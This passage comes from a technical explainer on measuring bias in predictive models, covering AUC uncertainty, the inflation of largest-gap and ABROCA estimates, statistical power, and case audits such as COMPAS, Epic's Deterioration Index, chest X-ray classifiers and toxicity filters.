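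Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues conclude that AUC is a poor signal of performance for small groups. Baker and colleagues answer that any measure is uncertain in small samples, and that AUC at least has a simple formula for its confidence interval. They are right about AUC but wrong that accuracy has no such formula, since accuracy is a proportion and proportions have a standard one.

DeLong's method estimates the standard error without assuming a shape for the score distributions. For each positive, the auditor calculates the share of negatives that the person outscores, and for each negative, the share of positives that outscore them. Then

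SE² = variance of the positives' shares / *n*₁ + variance of the negatives' shares / *n*₀.

For the six people in the first section, whose AUC was 0.72, this gives a standard error of 0.25. An auditor can also use a bootstrap, which creates thousands of new samples by drawing people at random from the original sample, with replacement, and calculates the AUC of each. The middle 95% of these AUCs form a confidence interval. The bootstrap also works for overlapping groups, such as women and Black women, if the auditor resamples people from the whole data set.

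### Why the largest gap is biased upwards

Chance inflates the measured gap more when an auditor reports the largest gap among many groups. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.80 in each of eight groups, and each group's sample contains 50 positives and 450 negatives. The measured AUCs will vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.039. The highest and lowest of eight draws from a normal distribution are 2.85 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected largest gap is 0.11 even though the true gap is zero.

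| Number of groups | Expected gap, 50 positives and 450 negatives each | Expected gap, 500 positives and 4,500 negatives each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

With eight of the smaller groups, one audit in 20 would find a gap above about 0.165 by chance alone. This bias may partly explain why the dropout study found larger gaps across four groups formed by sex and minority status than across two.

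A permutation test takes the number of groups into account. The auditor shuffles the group labels thousands of times, calculates the largest gap after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed gap. *KAISEN*, which uses such a test for error rates, shuffles labels separately among positives and negatives, so each group keeps its original number of both. Otherwise, a group with few positives would gain some when the labels were shuffled, and the test would understate how much that group's results vary by chance.

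A permutation test shows whether a gap is larger than chance would explain, but it doesn't estimate the true gap. A common bootstrap correction subtracts the average amount by which the gap grows when the auditor resamples the data. In the eight-group example, this would lower the expected gap only from 0.11 to about 0.06, so more than half of the bias would remain.

A simpler alternative is to estimate how much the true AUCs vary by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured AUCs. If the eight measured AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimated standard deviation of the true AUCs is √(0.05² − 0.039²), or about 0.03. If the difference is negative, the data give no sign of real variation.

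### Simulations of ABROCA

ABROCA is biased upwards even with two groups, because random crossings between the curves add to the area instead of cancelling. Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured this bias by simulating two groups with known AUCs, drawing their scores from normal distributions. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of each simulated data set, calculated ABROCA on the other 20%, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting.

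When both groups had the same true ROC curve, with an AUC of 0.80, the median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, 95% of the values were above roughly 0.03, so a researcher could easily mistake chance for bias. The values also had a long upper tail, especially when 90% of people belonged to one group or had the same outcome.

As the samples grew, ABROCA approached the true difference in AUC, because the simulated curves differed in no other way. ABROCA provides the most information beyond the AUC gap when the AUCs are similar and the curves cross, but chance also inflates it most in those cases. Borchers and Baker warn that published studies may contain false-positive findings of bias, but they don't estimate how many.

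The online-course results are probably not just noise of this kind. The courses averaged about 25,000 test students, and extrapolating from the simulations suggests that chance alone would produce an ABROCA of about 0.005 at that size. The value expected by chance would have been higher for small courses and unbalanced groups.

In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) looked for a significance test for ABROCA, found that none of four standard distributions fitted it well enough, and proposed a permutation test. In simulations with 1,000 test cases, split equally between two groups, the test had an 80% chance of detecting bias only if the true AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 cases. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a similar figure, about 2,700, for directly comparing AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75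 when groups and outcomes are balanced.

Imbalanced data makes differences even harder to detect. When 90% of the cases belonged to one group or had the same outcome, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 remained low even with 2,000 test cases. Test sets in studies of university students rarely exceed that size, so many of these studies can't show that a model is fair. Borchers suggests pooling data from several institutions.

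### How much data error rates need

The false-negative rate uses only positives, so its standard error is √(*f*(1 − *f*) / *n*₁), where *f* is the rate and *n*₁ is the number of positives. With 50 positives and a rate of 30%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. The rate would have to differ from that of a group with 500 positives by about 13 points for the difference to be significant.

This is nearly equivalent to the 0.08 needed for the AUC, though it looks much worse. For normal scores with equal variance and a threshold that flags 25% of negatives, an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a false-negative rate of 30%, and an AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a rate of 44%. The shortage of positives limits both measures. The false-positive rate is easier to estimate when positives are rare. With 450 negatives and a rate of 25%, its standard error is only 2 points. Small samples also inflate expected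 calibration error, and *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) introduces a version that depends less on sample size.

*KAISEN* gives a formula for the smallest difference in true-positive rates that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2*t*(1 − *t*) / *n*₁),

where *t* is a typical true-positive rate and *n*₁ is the number of positives in the smallest group. With *t* at 30% and 50 positives, the result is 26 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 1,300 positives in each group. *KAISEN* puts the requirement at roughly 8,000 people per group, although its own simulation gives a 73% chance of detection at that size and 88% at 12,000.

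The synthetic patient data in *KAISEN* show how easily an auditor can misread a non-significant result. The largest difference in error rates between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 positives, so the audit could not have reliably detected a difference smaller than 33 points.

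## Audits that computed several measures on the same model

An audit with plenty of data can still mislead if it reports only one measure. In *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022) found 12 studies that tested medical models for racial bias, nine of which used a single measure. One compared only AUCs and found no bias, while Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a care programme compared only calibration and found a good deal of bias. Eight of the 12 studies tried to reduce bias, and all eight succeeded by the measure their researchers had chosen. Audits that apply several measures to one model show how much the findings depend on the choice of measure.

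### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, journalists at the news organisation ProPublica tested the COMPAS score, which runs from 1 to 10, on defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a flag, and anyone with a new arrest within two years as a positive.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
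|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS score was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk. The score's developer, Northpointe, later became part of equivant. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the claim of bias on the grounds that the score's AUC and precision were similar for both races.

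Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, calculated AUCs for 5,278 of the defendants in ProPublica's data and found no significant difference between Black defendants (0.70) and white defendants (0.69). They also checked calibration by comparing rearrest rates within each risk category.

| COMPAS category | Rearrest rate, Black defendants | Rearrest rate, white defendants |
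|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

These rates are similar, and race did not significantly improve the prediction once Flores and colleagues accounted for the score. If the small differences are real, the score slightly understated risk for Black defendants relative to white defendants.

Both sides' figures are correct. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, ProPublica's error rates imply similar AUCs, 0.69 for Black defendants and 0.71 for white defendants. The two groups are at different points on nearly the same ROC curve, like groups A and B when they share a threshold. The difference in base rates also makes some conflict between the measures unavoidable. By Chouldechova's identity, a score with 63% precision and a 28% false-negative rate for both races would still have wrongly flagged 45% of Black non-reoffenders and 27%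 of white ones.

Northpointe had in mind a judge who sees a score and wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. It said ProPublica's error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner", and a judge indeed can't know in advance which defendants won't reoffend. ProPublica replied that the results look very different to defendants, particularly those wrongly labeled as future criminals.

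Of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45% were flagged as "higher risk". ProPublica's reply mistakenly describes this figure as the share of Black "higher risk" defendants who were misclassified. Of the Black defendants who were flagged, 37% did not reoffend, compared with 41% of flagged white defendants.

One of ProPublica's weaker arguments was that the score flagged more Black defendants than reoffended (59% compared with 51%) but fewer white defendants than reoffended (35% compared with 39%). A perfectly calibrated score can produce this pattern. In the running example, a threshold of 0.75 flags 34% of group A, where the base rate is 29%, and 16% of group B, where it is 20%.

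ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also cites likelihood ratios (the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate) of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own precision figures show the reverse, because the likelihood ratio leaves out the base rate. Unequal ratios also don't show that a score ranks one group less accurately. Groups A and B have identical ROC curves, but with a shared threshold of 0.5, their ratios are 2.2 and 3.2.

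Flores and colleagues also made weak arguments. They objected that ProPublica had combined the medium and high categories. But if only the high category counts as a flag, the false-positive rates in their table are 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, which raises the ratio from about two to about three. They also objected that Northpointe had designed the score for people on probation or parole. That is a fair criticism of Broward County, which used the score on people awaiting trial, but its errors could still affect those people.

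Both sides also relied on a data file that contained a serious mistake. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had correctly dropped non-reoffenders with less than two years of follow-up but had kept 998 reoffenders who should also have been dropped. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It doesn't change the false-positive rate, which is calculated only from non-reoffenders, and it barely changes the false-negative rate. But if the error rates stay the same, the corrected reoffending rate implies an overall precision of about 52% instead of 61%. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the precision figures that both sides quoted are too high.

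No analysis of these records could make all the measures agree, because the recorded base rates differ. The defence based on precision and calibration also depends on whether arrests reflect actual reoffending equally well for both races, which the records can't show. The AUCs don't settle the question either, since Kallus and Zhou's model for the same defendants had similar AUCs for both races but a cross-group gap of 0.21.

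### One threshold for patients whose scores differ

The Deterioration Index, sold by the records company Epic, estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to get dangerously worse. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) tested it on 13,737 patients at eight hospitals in the American Midwest. The hospitals ran the model without showing anyone its scores, so doctors could not have changed the outcomes by acting on them.

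The researchers took each patient's highest score during a hospital stay and checked whether the patient later went onto a ventilator, moved to intensive care or died. The overall AUC was 0.685. They divided each group's AUC, sensitivity (the true-positive rate) and precision by those of a reference group, measuring sensitivity and precision at the threshold that best balanced the two.

| Comparison | AUC ratio | Sensitivity ratio | Precision ratio |
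|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | Above 1 | 1.21 | 0.97 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native and White patients | Above 1 | 0.64 | About 1 or slightly lower |
| Patients under 60 and patients 60 or over | Above 1 | 0.56 | 1.56 |

The model's AUC was at least as high for patients under 60 as for older ones. But it flagged a much smaller share of the younger patients who deteriorated, and its flags for younger patients were correct more often. This pattern occurs when one group tends to have lower scores and only its most obvious cases reach a shared threshold.

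The result for American Indian and Alaska Native patients is less certain, because only 33 of their hospital stays ended in deterioration. Byrd and colleagues call all the subgroup comparisons exploratory. The measures were consistent, however, for patients who chose not to state their ethnicity, who had both a lower AUC (a ratio of 0.93) and lower sensitivity (0.76).

Byrd and colleagues ranked the groups by adding the three ratios together, which can hide a group's poor result on one measure. Patients under 60 have a total above 3.12, compared with exactly 3 for the reference group, so the model appears to favour them even though it misses their emergencies more often. The calibration curves covered all patients together and showed that the index consistently overstated risk.

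Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, tested image classifiers on three large collections of chest X-rays and a fourth that combined several sources. These classifiers can label an X-ray "no finding", meaning that they detect no disease. A false positive for this label is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. The study found that the classifiers consistently made this mistake more often for historically under-served patients.

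Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that a shared threshold and differences in the data could produce such a result even if the classifiers separated positives from negatives equally well in every group. This happens with groups A and B, where a shared threshold misses more of the positives in B although the AUCs are equal. They also objected that the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so biased labels could distort both the model and the audit.

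*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports results consistent with the point about thresholds, using a newer kind of model trained on images and text together. On MIMIC, the paper's largest X-ray collection, groups with more false positives for "no finding" tended to have fewer false negatives. If the model simply ranked some groups' scans less accurately, those groups would tend to have more of both errors. The inverse pattern suggests that the groups were at different points on fairly similar ROC curves, though differences in labelling could contribute.

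Sick patients may be harmed whichever explanation is correct. The false-positive rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points, so doctors relying on the label would miss disease more often in one of these groups. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. If a shared threshold is the cause and the labels are sound, a hospital could reduce the difference by changing thresholds, without retraining the model.

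### When AUC and error rates agree

AUC and error rates sometimes agree. Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, tested a model that predicts which cancer patients will die within 180 days. Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, planned to use it to prompt doctors to discuss patients' wishes for their care. The test set contained 43,274 patients. Before seeing the results, the hospital's clinical leaders decided that a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 for any two groups would count as no racial bias.

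| | Asian | Black | White | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| False-negative rate | 30% | 28% | 30% | 29% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 32% | 28% | 28% |
| Base rate | 9% | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| Precision | 19% | 28% | 21% | 25% |
| Death rate among unflagged patients | 4% | 7% | 5% | 5% |

The AUCs were almost identical. The ratios of true-positive rates, false-positive rates and overall flagging rates were within the limits for all six pairs of groups. The groups were large enough to make the estimates fairly precise. With stricter limits of 0.90 to 1.11, a few comparisons would have failed, mostly because the model flagged Black patients somewhat more often.

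Ganta and colleagues did not apply their limits to precision. It would have failed them, because precision for Asian patients was 0.68 times that for Black patients. The difference in base rates explains this gap.

The study does not report calibration, but the model might well have failed a test of calibration within groups. The last two rows of the table show that Black patients died more often than Asian patients, both among those the model flagged and among those it did not. This suggests that the same score meant a higher risk for Black patients.

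The scores are unlikely to match actual death rates in any group unless the researchers adjusted them afterwards. To help the model learn, they removed survivors from the training data so that patients who died made up half of it. About eight patients had survived for each one who died, so this would multiply the predicted odds of death by about eight, and a patient with a true risk of 11% would get a prediction of about 50%.

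For this use, equal false-negative rates probably matter more than equal precision, because a false alarm leads to a conversation, while a missed patient may die without having had one. Ganta and colleagues make the same argument, though they warn that too many false alarms in one group could lead doctors to ignore alerts for that group.

### How the measures move when the model changes

Comparing two versions of a model can show whether a change that narrows one gap also narrows the others. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, using the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California who had had surgery for colorectal cancer. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years. Doctors could use the predictions to decide how closely to monitor each patient.

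The researchers defined racial bias as a difference in accuracy between groups and measured it by subtracting the worst group's result from the best group's, which for AUC gives the AUC gap. They tested one model that ignored race and ethnicity and another that included them and let their effect vary with cancer stage. Error rates, precision and net benefit are for a threshold of 5%, which is low enough to flag most patients because missing a recurrence is much worse than an unnecessary test. Each cell gives the result without race and ethnicity, then with them.

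| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.71 |
| False-negative rate | 3% → 8% | 8% → 7% | 12% → 9% | 10% → 2% |
| False-positive rate | 69% → 64% | 65% → 75% | 70% → 76% | 64% → 82% |
| Precision | 13% → 13% | 20% → 18% | 17% → 16% | 16% → 14% |
| Net benefit, share of maximum | 63% → 60% | 73% → 71% | 65% → 66% | 66% → 68% |

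The model without race had its highest AUC among Black patients, but also its worst calibration. The calibration slope for Black patients was 1.51, which means that predictions were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. The model also missed a larger share of recurrences among Black patients than among white patients. But the study had only about 75 recurrences among Black patients, and the confidence intervals for the two false-negative rates overlap.

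Adding race improved the calibration slope for Black patients to 1.09. It also reduced the AUC gap from 0.073 to 0.047, a small change compared with the uncertainty in either figure. Khor and colleagues count this as a reduction in bias, but the gap shrank because the highest AUC fell, and no group's AUC rose.

Adding race to the model slightly narrowed the range of false-negative rates across groups, from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points, but widened the range of false-positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8. White patients had the lowest recurrence rate, and the new model flagged fewer of them and more of everyone else. The overall false-negative rate hardly changed, at 7.2% without race and 7.3% with it, so the new model mainly shifted missed recurrences from other groups to white patients.

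At the 5% threshold, net benefit rose for Hispanic and Asian patients but fell for white and Black patients, even though calibration had improved for Black patients. For Hispanic patients, flagging everyone would have given a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than with any of the models Khor and colleagues tried. Comparing gaps between groups can't show that a group would be better off without the model.

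Khor and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each group. These models had the most equal false-negative rates, with a range of 1.2 points, but the widest range of false-positive rates, 24.1 points. The AUC in every group was also lower than with the model that ignored race.

A similar conflict appears in toxicity filters when researchers change the training method instead of the inputs. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained one language model three ways on 160,000 online comments from Jigsaw. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all comments. Reweighting gives more weight to comments from rare groups. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) repeatedly shifts weight towards whichever group currently has the highest loss. The table gives results for 276 test comments that mention white people and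 for the 18,217 background comments that mention no identity.

| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration error (ECE), comments mentioning white people | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| Calibration error (ECE), background | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Error rate minus background error rate, threshold 0.5 | 20 points | 22 points | 21 points |

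Both fairness methods raised the BPSN AUC for all eight identities that Surana tested, so harmless comments about an identity less often outscored toxic background comments. They also lowered the BNSP AUC wherever there were enough toxic comments to measure it, so toxic comments about an identity less often outscored harmless background comments. Surana reports that AUC within each group did not change, but gives the figures only for ordinary training, where they range from 0.756 to 0.933. Both methods therefore seem to have shifted the groups' scores relative to each other without improving the ranking within each group, a change that an audit based on the AUC gap would have missed.

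Reweighting and group DRO both made calibration worse, but in different ways. Reweighting roughly tripled the calibration gap between the background and comments about white people, and widened the gap for the other seven identities. Group DRO left no significant gap for any identity, but only because it made the background almost as badly calibrated as everything else. An AUC gap can also close this way, when AUC falls for the best-served group.

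Small samples inflate ECE. This inflation probably accounts for some of the gaps under ordinary training, and Surana's bootstrap intervals don't correct for it. The gap of 0.232 under reweighting is much harder to attribute to chance.

The training method also affects how safely a site can use the scores. With ordinary training, no harmless comment about white people, Muslims or gay people scored above 0.99. With reweighting, between 2.5% and 4.3% of them did, and with Group DRO, between 1.5% and 3.3% did. A site that used either of these two methods and automatically deleted comments scoring above 0.99 would therefore remove some harmless ones.

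Another common precaution is to send uncertain cases to human moderators. With ordinary training, setting aside the 30% of comments the model was least confident about reduced the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. It helped much less with comments about white people, where the error rate was still 11 points above the background's. Under Group DRO, setting uncertain comments aside raised the error rate on the rest, because the model's confidence no longer indicated whether it was right.

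Surana considers reweighting the more defensible of the two fairness methods. It ranks comments across groups slightly better, but a site that uses the scores as probabilities might reasonably prefer ordinary training to either method.

### The audits side by side

| Case | AUC | Calibration | Error rates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 0.70 and 0.69 | Similar rearrest rates in each category | False positives 45% and 23%; false negatives 28% and 48% | AUC and calibration agree; error rates conflict with both |
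| Deterioration Index, under 60 compared with 60 or over | Ratio above 1 | Risk too high overall | Sensitivity ratio 0.56 | AUC hides a large difference in missed cases |
| Chest X-rays, under-served patients | Possibly equal, according to critics | – | More sick patients called healthy | Cause disputed |
| Cancer mortality, four racial groups | 0.75–0.77 | Not reported; death rates suggest a difference | False negatives 28–30%; false positives 28–32% | AUC and error rates agree; precision differs |
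| Colorectal cancer, model without race | 0.72–0.79, highest for Black patients | Worst for Black patients (slope 1.51) | False negatives 3–12%, lowest for white patients | AUC conflicts with calibration |
| Colorectal cancer, model with race | 0.71–0.76 | Better for Black patients (slope 1.09) | False negatives 2–9%; false positives 64–82% | AUC gap narrows; false-positive gap widens |
| Toxicity, reweighting | Unchanged within groups; BPSN up, BNSP down | Larger gaps for every identity | Some gaps wider, others narrower | Cross-group ranking conflicts with calibration |
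| Toxicity, Group DRO | Unchanged within groups; BPSN up, BNSP down | No significant gaps, but poor for everyone | Some gaps wider, others narrower | Equal calibration hides poor calibration |
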